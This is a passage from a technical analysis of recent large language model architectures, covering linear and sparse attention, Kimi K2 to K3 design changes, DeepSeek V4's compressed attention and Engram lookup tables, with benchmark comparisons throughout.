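| Full (no conversion) | 85.4% | 75.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8% | 64.0% |
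| Gated DeltaNet, simplified to reuse more of the old weights | 81.8% | 67.0% |
| Sliding-window, alternating layers | 65.9% | 44.9% |
| Sliding-window, layers chosen by a search | 83.7% | 69.6% |

The converted model kept a larger share of full-attention layers than Kimi Linear but still lost 11 points with Gated DeltaNet at the longer length. A plausible reason is that Kimi Linear was trained with linear layers from the start, while the converted model had to adapt weights learned for full attention.

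The Chinese company MiniMax had similar trouble with models whose attention was designed to use less compute. MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* reports that its earlier linear hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01, matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time but showed clear deficits at larger scale in reasoning that combines several facts. For M2, the company tried many mixtures of full and sliding-window attention, with up to trillions of tokens of further training. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, full attention and one of these mixtures each scored 99 on two RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens, but on a word-counting task at 128,000, full attention scored 90 and the mixture 72. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that after instruction tuning, the mixtures did significantly worse on agent tasks and other tests beyond 32,000 tokens. MiniMax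 therefore kept full attention in every layer of M2.

Xiaomi got a different result. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that mixing sliding-window and full attention matches or beats using full attention alone once each head has a learned "sink", which lets it give little or no attention to any token. MiniMax had also tried sink tokens, so whether sinks help may depend on other details of the design.

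MiniMax's main follow-up to its own result, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), came a month after the M2 report. It replaced the fixed window with an indexer that selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens separately for each group of heads. The researchers trained two models on 3 trillion tokens, each with 109 billion total and 6 billion active parameters. One used full attention throughout, and the other switched to sparse attention after the first 40 billion tokens. Their loss curves were almost indistinguishable, and the sparse model scored higher on 24 of 30 benchmarks. A third model, converted from full to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens, scored higher than the full-attention model on 14 benchmarks, lower on 15 and the same on one.

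After further training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.0 for full attention. On HELMET, another long-context test, it scored 45.9 against 46.5, and it was 2.1 points lower on the part that involves retrieving and ranking documents. Lai and colleagues say this retrieval gap still needs work, but MiniMax still used the design in M3.

These results suggest that choosing tokens by their content is safer than using a fixed window or converting a trained model to linear attention. With DeepSeek's method, a model still loses whatever the indexer fails to select, so *GLM-5* overstates the case when it calls the method "lossless by construction". In Z.ai's own test on a smaller model, training only the indexer lowered the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4. Training the whole model on 150 billion more tokens brought the score back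 to within 0.4 points of the original.

The indexer also limits the saving. By the formula in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the sparse model needs 28.4 times fewer attention operations than full attention at about a million tokens, and the indexer accounts for 89% of those that remain. The indexer's work grows with the length of the text as fast as full attention's, so the reduction can never exceed 32 times. Measured speedups are smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text. To reduce the remaining work, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averages the indexer's keys over short blocks and scores each block once, and DeepSeek V4 also compresses what attention has to search.

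### Limits that scale doesn't remove

Moonshot and Alibaba both kept full attention in a quarter of their layers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. They argue that a model's access to earlier tokens limits what it can do, and that making the model larger doesn't remove those limits. In their account, a capable model needs both a compact running state and an index of exact past tokens that grows with the text.

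The case for the index is a counting argument. Suppose a text contains N unrelated facts of b bits each, and the model's state can hold B bits. If the facts don't all fit, the model must lose, on average, at least

b × (1 − B / (N × b))

bits of each one. With 1,000 facts of 8 bits and a state of 1,000 bits, that is at least 7 of every 8 bits. More parameters don't help unless they also enlarge the state, because training fixed them before the text arrived.

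The case for the state is less certain because it depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. If the conjecture is true, full attention with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long chains of changes, such as repeated swaps of the same five objects. Both arguments assume that the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning or using tools.

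Chen and colleagues tested the first argument on models with about a million parameters or fewer. Each model read 512 tokens containing up to 128 key-value pairs, then had to recall one value. There were 256 possible values, so a random guess would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

| Model, with 128 pairs to remember | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| State of 64 numbers | 99.4% |
| Same state plus one layer of full attention | 0.0% |
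| Same state plus attention to a recent window only | 99.5% |
| Two layers of full attention, no state | 91% |

Chen and colleagues point out that the added layer stores every token, so the second model has far more memory than the first. The test shows that a small state can't replace an index, which the counting argument already implied. More surprisingly, the model in the last row could read every pair and still failed, so at this size being able to read the pairs doesn't guarantee that a model learns to use them.

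MiniMax's models that mix sliding-window and full attention are a larger example of the same problem. Their full-attention layers gave them access to the whole text, yet they still fell behind at 128,000 tokens. The hypothesis is therefore most useful as a necessary condition. It explains why Moonshot couldn't simply use KDA in every layer, but not why Kimi Linear beat full attention on short tests, where full attention already had access to the whole text.

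Chen and colleagues also surveyed 140 released architectures. Of the 61 that mix full attention with a less computationally demanding alternative, 57% use full attention in between a twelfth and a quarter of their layers, and the median is a sixth. The researchers concede that computational demands alone could explain this agreement. They also state that no measurement of released models can settle their causal claim, because such models differ in much more than architecture. Their own experiments fully supported 11 of 19 predictions and partly supported seven, while one prediction failed.

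### What the savings can buy

Cheaper attention can still raise capability indirectly. For the same money, a company can train on longer texts, let the model reason for longer or run more reinforcement learning. Each route has two steps. The savings have to fund the extra training or reasoning, which then has to improve scores. The papers measure the savings well but rarely test both steps together.

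**Longer training contexts.** *GLM-5* says that sparse attention allowed Z.ai to scale to 744 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens. Its own timeline doesn't support this, because Z.ai switched to sparse attention only at the end of that training, just before the 20 billion tokens of sparse adaptation. The switch could have reduced the compute needed for later training and serving, but hardly for pretraining. Alibaba also introduced sparse attention into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next late, when it was already training on sequences of 256,000 tokens. Neither company reports how much worse a model would be if the compute needed for full attention had limited it to shorter training texts.

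DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale has the same architecture as V3.2, but DeepSeek penalized long answers less in training, and the model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek also trained it only on reasoning tasks and added data on mathematical proofs, so longer answers may not be the only cause. The result also doesn't show that the model needed sparse attention to reason for longer. Reducing attention's computation matters less for answers of moderate length, as Kimi Linear's equal speed on prompts of up to 16,000 tokens suggests. The savings should be greatest for agents that carry long histories of files and tool results.

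Moonshot has the closest thing to a direct test of whether replacing attention makes reinforcement learning more efficient. It trained Kimi Linear and the full-attention version on the same mathematics problems, with the same algorithm and settings. Kimi Linear's accuracy on the training problems rose faster and the gap widened. It also improved more on MATH500 and AIME 2025. This shows that Kimi Linear learned more from the same training. Any efficiency gain from faster generation would be additional, and the comparison doesn't measure it.

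DeepSeek says that ordinary attention's inefficiency on long sequences hinders effective post-training. After adopting sparse attention, it used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pretraining. V3.2 and V3.2-Exp have the same architecture, so any difference between their scores comes from training. It is unknown how much of that post-training DeepSeek could have done with full attention and the same compute. Measuring this would require training two versions of one model, one with full attention and one with sparse, using reinforcement learning on long tasks for the same number of processor hours. Lai and colleagues list reinforcement learning with their own sparse attention as a next step.

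## From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3: more parameters and a new design together

Kimi K2, from July 2025, closely follows DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot made two main changes to DeepSeek's design and tested both on small models. For Kimi K3, from July 2026, Moonshot changed the size, the experts, the attention, the connections between layers and the training all at once, so K3 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in almost every part.

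### Two changes to DeepSeek-V3

K2 keeps V3's 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers, latent attention, and use of eight routed experts plus one shared expert per token. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), it stores 384 experts per layer instead of 256 and has 64 attention heads instead of 128. Total parameters rose from 671 billion to 1.04 trillion, while active parameters fell from 37 billion to 32.6 billion. Active parameters fell because K2 has 64 fewer heads, which would hold about 5 billion weights at V3's dimensions.

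Moonshot chose the number of experts by training small models with about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations each. Every model ran eight routed experts and one shared expert, and only the number stored varied. Storing more experts consistently lowered the loss. The table shows how much more computation the less sparse models needed than a model with a sparsity factor of 48 to reach a validation loss of 1.5.

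| Sparsity factor | Computation needed to match a factor of 48 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.69 times as much |
| 16 | 1.39 times as much |
| 32 (as in DeepSeek-V3) | 1.15 times as much |

Moonshot also tried a factor of 64 but settled on 48, because more experts make the training and serving systems more complex.

Moonshot tested the number of attention heads by training pairs of models on the same number of tokens, one with as many heads as layers and the other with twice as many. Doubling the heads lowered validation loss by 0.5% to 1.2%. In K2, however, going from 64 to 128 heads would add 83% to the computation needed to run it at a context of 128,000 tokens. By the end of a text that long, comparing tokens already takes about five times as many operations as using all of K2's active weights, and doubling the heads would double the operations for comparing tokens.

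The two changes have roughly offsetting effects on loss. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 15% advantage in computation lowers the loss by about 0.7%, which is within the range of the increase that Moonshot accepted by halving the heads. At equal computation that increase would be smaller, since a model with more heads does more work per token. Compared with V3, K2's design mainly uses more memory in exchange for less computation on long texts.

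K2 still scored higher than the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, but the gains were very uneven:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 49.5% | 2.8 |
| OJBench (competitive programming) | 24.0% | 27.1% | 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.4% | 75.1% | 6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 46.9% | 53.7% | 6.8 |
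| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 48.8% | 66.1% | 17.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 38.8% | 65.8% | 27.0 |

The two largest gains are on agent tasks, for which Moonshot generated training examples with more than 20,000 synthetic tools. There is no obvious reason why a larger pool of experts would help most on those tasks. Training data also affected factual knowledge. When Moonshot trained an early K2 checkpoint on the same text ten times, it correctly answered 23.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of facts. When Moonshot instead trained it once on ten rewordings of the text, with no change to the model, it answered 28.9% correctly.

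### What changed in K3

The table below combines the dimensions published by Kimi with those in *Kimi K2*.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Routed experts run and stored | 8 of 256 | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Sparsity factor | 32 | 48 | 56 |
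| Shared experts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers a routed expert receives | 7,168 | 7,168 | 3,584 |
| Expert's own width | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 96 |
| Attention | Latent in every layer | Latent in every layer | Linear in 69 layers, latent in 24 |

K3's expert layers are a version of NVIDIA's LatentMoE with twofold compression. K3's experts are 3,584 by 3,072, which is much closer than NVIDIA's to the nearly square shape that worked best in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

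K3 runs a larger share of its weights on each token than K2 does (3.7% versus 3.1%), because active parameters grew by a factor of 3.2 and total parameters by a factor of 2.7. Moonshot nevertheless describes K3 as a step toward greater sparsity, and the sparsity factor rose from 48 to 56. The table below uses the published dimensions to show where the additional active weights are. The K3 column adds up to the official figure. The K2 column relies on the assumption that a few dimensions match V3's, and its total is 3% too low.

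| Active parameters (billions) | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 21.1 | 48.6 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| Attention | 6.2 | 36.2 |
| Matrices that compress and expand expert vectors | none | 4.7 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Total | 31.7 | 104.2 |

Attention accounts for 30 billion of the roughly 72 billion active parameters added in K3. K3 has more layers and more heads, and its linear-attention layers use full-size matrices where latent attention uses narrow ones. Moonshot's controlled test of linear attention compared models with nearly equal parameter counts, but K3 has six times as many attention weights as K2. Some of any gain attributed to the new attention design could therefore come from the additional active parameters.

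As texts get longer, K3's lighter attention offsets more of the computation that those extra weights add. While reading a prompt, K2 compares each token with all the earlier ones in 61 layers, and K3 does so in only 24. At position 100,000, K2 needs about 315 billion operations per token and K3 about 356 billion, only 13% more, although K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters. Beyond about 140,000 tokens, K3 needs fewer operations than K2.

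The KV cache shrinks too. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that K3 stores about 28 kilobytes per token, compared with 70 for K2. K3 also needs a fixed 232 megabytes per conversation for its linear layers, so it uses less memory than K2 only for texts longer than about 5,500 tokens. K3's weights would take 5.6 terabytes in 16-bit format, but Moonshot trains the routed experts to work with 4-bit weights, which reduces the total to about 1.6 terabytes.

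### Attention Residuals

One of K3's new components adds almost no parameters. In an ordinary transformer, every attention or feed-forward step adds its output to the token's vector, so a late step receives the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, each with a weight of one.

*Attention Residuals* (Moonshot's Kimi Team, 2026) describes several drawbacks of this arrangement. The sum grows with depth, so each output becomes a smaller part of it. Later steps learn to produce larger and larger outputs to have any influence, which can make training unstable. A late step also can't read one early output separately, because the sum has mixed them all together.

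Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum with a weighted average that each step computes for each token:

1. The step rescales every earlier output to a standard size and takes its dot product with w, a learned vector that belongs to that step.
2. It converts the dot products into weights that add up to one.
3. It uses these weights to average the earlier outputs, and the result is its input.

In symbols, with v₀ for the embedding and vᵢ for the output of step i, the input is

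h = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(w · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(w · norm(vⱼ))

If three earlier outputs have dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention applies the same operation to earlier tokens instead of earlier steps.

For K3, the full method would keep up to 187 vectors per token, one for the embedding and two for each layer. Large training runs spread the layers over many processors, which would have to send these vectors to one another. Moonshot therefore uses a block version, which adds up layer outputs as usual within each block of layers and takes the weighted average only across blocks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes seven blocks of 12 layers and a final one of nine, giving nine sources including the embedding.

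The vectors w add about 1.3 million weights to K3, less than a millionth of its total, so any improvement has to come from the design and not from size. The fitted scaling curves in *Attention Residuals* are

- ordinary sum: L = 1.891 × C^−0.057
- block version: L = 1.870 × C^−0.058
- full version: L = 1.865 × C^−0.057

where L is the loss and C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days (one is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations). At C = 5.6, the loss is 1.714 with the ordinary sum and 1.692 with the block version. The ordinary model would need 1.25 times the computation to catch up.

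It is safer to assume that this factor stays at 1.25 than to extrapolate the block version's slightly steeper slope, which would raise it to about 1.5 at K3's scale. The difference in slope is probably rounding or noise, because the same curves imply that the block version overtakes the full version, which it only approximates, at about 15 petaflop/s-days.

Moonshot also trained the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear model with and without the change, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The version with the change scored higher on every test, with MMLU rising from 73.5% to 74.6% and GPQA Diamond from 36.9% to 44.4%. The size of the GPQA Diamond gain is uncertain because the test has only 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

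An outside test supports the result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, close to Moonshot's 0.022. Scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro and 4.9 on GSM8K. Moonshot reports that the method adds less than 2% to inference latency.

### Keeping 896 experts stable

Moonshot calls its expert layer Stable LatentMoE because it adds fixes for two problems that get worse with so many small experts. One is that a vector's values can grow out of control. The vector goes through about four matrix multiplications in a row on its way through a routed expert, with nothing to limit its size, so K3 adds two limits.

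The layer rescales the combined output of the experts to a standard size before expanding it. In the notation used earlier for LatentMoE, the output becomes

y = x + S(x) + W↑ norm(Σ gᵢEᵢ(W↓x))

Each expert also caps the numbers it computes. A common feed-forward design multiplies two numbers for each hidden unit, one of which acts as a gate. K3 first passes both through the function β × tanh(x/β), with β = 4 for the gate and β = 25 for the other number, so the product cannot exceed 100. Ordinary values hardly change. With β = 25, an input of 2 becomes 1.996, but an input of 100 becomes just under 25.

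The other problem is uneven use of the experts. DeepSeek's remedy raises or lowers each expert's bias by a fixed step, however large the imbalance is, and Li and colleagues found that it began to hurt performance with several hundred experts. K3 calculates the needed bias directly from the router's scores, a method that Moonshot calls Quantile Balancing:

1. For each token, the router finds the 17 highest scores, including the current biases. The first 16 experts run, and the 17th score becomes the token's cutoff.
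2. For each expert, the training program subtracts every token's cutoff from the expert's score without its bias. The results are the expert's margins.
3. If an expert should receive q tokens, its new bias is minus its (q + 1)th largest margin, which leaves exactly q margins above zero.
4. The program shifts all the biases so that they average zero and applies them in the next training step.

Suppose an expert should receive two tokens and its largest margins are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its new bias is −0.2, which leaves only the first two above zero. In practice the balance is only approximate, because the cutoffs move when all the biases change and the next batch contains different text.

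K3 also limits how quickly the state in Kimi Delta Attention can fade. A single token can now reduce an entry to no less than e⁻⁵ (about 0.7%) of its value. This limit keeps intermediate results in a range that the processors' fastest matrix units can handle, so its main benefit is speed.

Kimi reports one direct comparison about stability, between two vision encoders. When K3 started with an existing encoder, pretrained to match images with captions, the size of its training updates spiked severely. Training a new encoder from scratch removed the spikes and matched the old one on visual benchmarks.

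The contribution of such measures is hard to express in benchmark points because they are meant to prevent failed training runs. If Moonshot could not have trained 896 experts without them, part of the apparent benefit of size depends on them.

### What the factor of 2.5 includes

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over K2. That figure comes from comparing scaling curves and measures the combined effect of linear attention, Attention Residuals, sparser expert layers, and new training and data recipes.

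Separate experiments suggest roughly how much of this could come from the architecture. The first row below is Moonshot's measurement, and the others are earlier results converted into amounts of computation.

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Attention Residuals | 1.25 times |
| Three linear layers for each full-attention layer | about 1.25 times |
| Twofold compression of expert inputs, from the tests by Wang and colleagues | 1.07 to 1.18 times |
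| Sparsity factor from 48 to 56, extrapolated from K2's experiment | about 1.05 times |
| All four multiplied together | 1.8 to 1.9 times |

That would leave a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for training and data. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture would provide about 60% to 70% of the efficiency gain. The estimate could easily be too high, because the savings may overlap when one model uses all four changes. It could also be too low, since NVIDIA's larger experiments implied a saving by a factor of 1.5 for LatentMoE alone, though they used fourfold compression.

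Other evidence suggests that at least one of the training changes is valuable. K3's optimizer treats each attention head separately, the same correction that raised most of Z.ai's test scores. New data makes the gain harder to measure, because a different mixture can lower the loss on one held-out text more than on another. The factor of 2.5 would then depend partly on which text Moonshot used for testing.

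K3 also used more computation per token than K2, so efficiency explains only part of the improvement. Effective computation is the amount K2's recipe would have needed to get the same result, and it grew by the actual increase in computation multiplied by 2.5. Since the two factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the credit between them. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, computation rose 3.2 times, in line with active parameters. Effective computation then rose 8 times, and the share due to efficiency is ln 2.5 / ln 8 = 44%.

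| Assumed training tokens for K3 | Computation relative to K2 | Effective computation relative to K2 | Share due to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion, as for K2 | 3.2 times | 8 times | 44% |
| 31 trillion | 6.4 times | 16 times | 33% |

Both token counts for K3 are assumptions because, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, Moonshot disclosed no details of its training data at launch. In these two cases, if the architecture provides 60% to 70% of the efficiency gain, it accounts for about 20% to 30% of the whole improvement. The larger part comes from using more computation, either on more active parameters or on more text.

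Total parameters affect this calculation only through the sparsity factor, which hardly rose. Most of the growth to K3's 2.78 trillion parameters was needed to enlarge the active part of the model while keeping it about as sparse as before.

The choice of K2 as the baseline also matters, because K2.5 and K2.6 had already received twice as much pretraining as K2. If K3 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, it would have used only 1.6 times as much computation as they did, and the share due to efficiency could be as high as 66%. That share would be lower if K2.5's second round of pretraining already used some of the improved data recipes.

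### K3's scores against the K2 family

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6. Moonshot's own results on GPQA Diamond cover more of the series:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Wrong answers | Change from the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 75.1% | 24.9% | |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84.5% | 15.5% | Long reasoning |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.6% | 12.4% | More pretraining and later training |
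| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 6.5% | Size, architecture and training |

Training and longer reasoning halved the errors while the language model's size and design stayed the same. Moving to K3, which changed all of these at once, nearly halved the errors again.

The web-search test BrowseComp gives more of a clue about attention. K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 74.9% when the program around it discarded old material from its context. K3 scores 90.4% with its full context of a million tokens and 91.2% when the program compresses the history. The gain from managing context therefore fell from about 14 points to less than one.

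More efficient attention probably helped here, because it made such long contexts practical in training and use. But Moonshot also trained K3 with reinforcement learning on agent tasks up to a million tokens long. For this, it trained nine specialist models covering general, agent and programming tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a single model to imitate them. Either the attention or this training could explain the result, and each may have depended on the other.

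### K3.1 Pro: the same model with more training

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, 99 days after K3. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot did no new pretraining. The company used much more computation for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, so the gains came without any reported change in architecture.

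Those gains were large. Artificial Analysis gives K3.1 Pro about 55 points and K3 about 44 on the October version of the Intelligence Index. TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

The 11-point gain can't be compared directly with the 13 points that separated K3 from K2.6, because the index changed in between. K3 scored 57 on the July version. Still, three months of further training produced a gain that looks similar in size to the one from a new architecture, 2.7 times the parameters and new training combined. K3's larger size may have contributed to the second gain too, since the same reinforcement learning might have done less for a model the size of K2.

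## DeepSeek V4: two sizes of one design, and parameters kept in lookup tables

In April 2026, DeepSeek released preview versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro, which differ greatly in size but use the same kinds of attention and experts. They were trained on almost the same amount of text and went through the same later training, so comparing them gives a better idea of what size adds than comparing Kimi K2 with K3. The V4 figures in the table come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table also includes V3.2, which has the same dimensions as V3.

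| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 671 | 284 | 1,600 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 37 | 13 | 49 |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | 61 |
| Vector width | 7,168 | 4,096 | 7,168 |
| Routed experts run and stored | 8 of 256 | 6 of 256 | 6 of 384 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | at least 15.7 | 32 | 33 |
| Pretraining operations | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

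V3.2's token count includes both V3's original pretraining and the later training for sparse attention. The last row assumes 6 operations per active parameter per token.

V4-Pro differs from V4-Flash in more than size. It stores 5.6 times as many weights but uses only 3.8 times as many on each token, so it is sparser. DeepSeek also trained it at a lower learning rate and kept full attention for longer at the start of training. Comparing the two shows how much a model with four times the training computation gains, but can't separate the effect of total parameters from that of active ones.

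### What the larger model does better

DeepSeek ran the three base models on 24 tests under the same settings. Here are the average changes by type of test, in points:

| Type of test | Number of tests | V3.2 to V4-Flash | V4-Flash to V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 4 | +2.9 | +16.4 |
| Exams in many subjects | 8 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| Language and reasoning | 5 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Programming and mathematics | 6 | +0.3 | +2.4 |
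| Long documents | 1 | +4.5 | +6.8 |

Greater size improves recall of facts far more than other abilities. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Flash scores 30.1% and V4-Pro 55.2%. Part of the contrast arises because both models already score around 90% on several other exams, which leaves little room to improve. But V4-Pro also makes 36% fewer errors than V4-Flash on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 17% fewer on the mathematics test MATH. This fits the earlier evidence that stored parameters mainly help knowledge.

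The finished models show a similar pattern. Both can reason at several levels of effort, and the table includes V4-Pro at the two highest.

| Test | V4-Flash, maximum effort | V4-Pro, high effort | V4-Pro, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 34.1% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.1% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.8% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
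| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 33.0% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 56.9% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 73.2% | 80.4% | 83.4% |

V4-Flash can make up for its smaller size in mathematics by reasoning for longer. At maximum effort it beats V4-Pro at high effort on both mathematics tests, but it remains 12 points behind on factual questions. V4-Pro also has a clear lead on two of the agent tasks, which take many steps and may require knowledge of tools and websites as well as reasoning.

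Later training can outweigh this difference in size, at least for a while. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that a new round of fine-tuning, with no change in architecture, lifted the July 31 version of V4-Flash past V4-Pro on independent tests. V4-Pro then received its own update, which the research firm SemiAnalysis labels checkpoint 0813 in its model notes. In a comparison DeepSeek published in September, V4-Pro led V4-Flash on all 15 tests that had scores for both models. Both scored about 2 points higher on GPQA Diamond than in April, so these were probably the updated versions. If so, the larger model regained its lead once it also had more training.

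### Why V4-Flash beats a model twice its size

V4-Flash stores 58% fewer weights than V3.2 and uses 65% fewer on each token, yet its base model scores higher on 17 of the 24 tests, including 11 of the 12 on facts and exam subjects. If size decided the scores, V4-Flash should have lost on almost every test, and by the most on knowledge. Its clearest loss was on BigCodeBench, a programming test, where it scored 56.8% against V3.2's 63.9%.

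Training on twice as much text only partly explains how V4-Flash matches V3.2. Even with the extra text, V4-Flash used only about 70% as much pretraining computation. Matching V3.2 therefore implies a scaling efficiency of at least 1.4, which must come from better data or a better design. This figure is rough because it assumes that equal benchmark scores mean equal loss.

DeepSeek changed the data, the attention, the optimizer and the connections between layers together, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports no experiment that removes just one of these changes from the full model. The pattern of scores still gives some evidence of which changes mattered.

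**Data.** DeepSeek filtered automatically generated web pages out of the training data and added more multilingual text, scientific papers and other long documents. V4-Flash gained 4.4 points on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in many languages, but lost 0.3 on GSM8K, the English test MGSM derives from. It also gained 3.5 points on MultiLoKo, a test of local knowledge in many languages. There is no obvious reason why a new optimizer or attention design would help more in other languages than in English, so better multilingual data is the most likely cause. The evidence isn't strong, because V4-Pro scores slightly lower than V4-Flash on MGSM.

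**Attention.** The 4.5-point gain on long documents could come from the new attention, but DeepSeek also collected more long documents for training. Compression, like V3.2's token selection, adds no information, so the training data again seems the more natural explanation.

DeepSeek switched to Muon, an optimizer Moonshot was already using, for most of the model's weights. It reports faster convergence and steadier training but gives no figure for how much computation this saved.

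**Connections between layers.** V4 carries four vectors per token from layer to layer instead of the usual one, and updates them after every attention or expert step by

X ← BX + C × F(AX)

Here X holds the four vectors and F is the step. The weights in A mix the four vectors into one input for the step, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the old vectors with one another. The model calculates A, B and C from X. Each row and column of B adds up to one, which prevents the vectors from growing as they pass through many layers. DeepSeek found that an earlier version without this limit was often unstable in deep models. Moonshot measured a saving of 1.25 times from the Attention Residuals in Kimi K3, which have the same general aim as this change, so a similar gain is plausible for V4 but unmeasured.

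### Compressed attention at a million tokens

V3.2's sparse attention still scores every earlier token before choosing which ones to read. V4 first combines groups of tokens into single cache entries, so there is less to score and less to store. It uses two forms of compression in alternating layers:

- In compressed sparse attention, each entry stands for four tokens. An indexer scores the entries, and attention reads the best 512 in V4-Flash or 1,024 in V4-Pro.
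- In heavily compressed attention, each entry stands for 128 tokens, and attention reads all of them.

An entry is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, with learned weights. Averaging loses some detail about individual tokens, so every layer also attends to the latest 128 tokens without compression.

One million tokens into a text, a layer of the first kind has 250,000 entries to score, compared with a million in V3.2. A layer of the second kind has about 7,800 entries and no indexer. Across all its layers, V4-Pro scores roughly an eighth as many entries as V3.2.

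| At one million tokens, relative to V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per generated token | 10% | 27% |
| KV cache | 7% | 10% |

V4-Pro needs about a quarter of V3.2's computation even though it has more active parameters. This figure also includes savings from lower-precision arithmetic, because DeepSeek converts lower-precision operations to an equivalent number of 8-bit operations.

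*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second in V4-Flash. At the published dimensions, its cache takes about 3.5 kilobytes per token, and the 20 heavily compressed layers use less than 0.1 kilobytes of that. Any further reduction therefore had to come almost entirely from the other 21 layers.

Even with compression, V4-Pro's accuracy in DeepSeek's retrieval test is stable only up to 128,000 tokens. It then declines, although it remains fairly high at a million. Without a version of V4 that uses full attention, it's impossible to tell how much of this decline comes from compression.

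### How Engram looks up phrases

V4's first three expert layers use a fixed formula, called a hash function, instead of a learned router. The formula chooses experts based on the current token's number in the vocabulary. Engram, another DeepSeek design, uses the same kind of formula to choose stored vectors instead of experts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram in January, but neither V4-Flash nor V4-Pro has it.

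The motivation is that a transformer has to work out even fixed phrases by computation. In an example they cite, a model needs about six layers to turn the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the person. A table could supply much of this immediately. At each token, an Engram layer does the following:

1. It replaces the latest tokens with standard forms, so that "Apple" with and without a capital letter count as the same.
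2. It takes the last two tokens as one short phrase and the last three as another. (Such phrases are called n-grams.)
3. Eight hash functions turn each phrase into row numbers in eight tables, and the layer reads one vector from each.
4. It joins these vectors together and uses two learned matrices to turn them into a key k and a value v.
5. It compares k with the token's current vector h, which gives a gate α between 0 and 1, and adds α × v to h.

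The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where d is the width of h and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate matters because a row always holds the same numbers, whatever the rest of the text is about. Different phrases can also land on the same row, since there are far more possible phrases than rows. Using eight tables makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows, and the gate can shut out a vector that doesn't fit the context.

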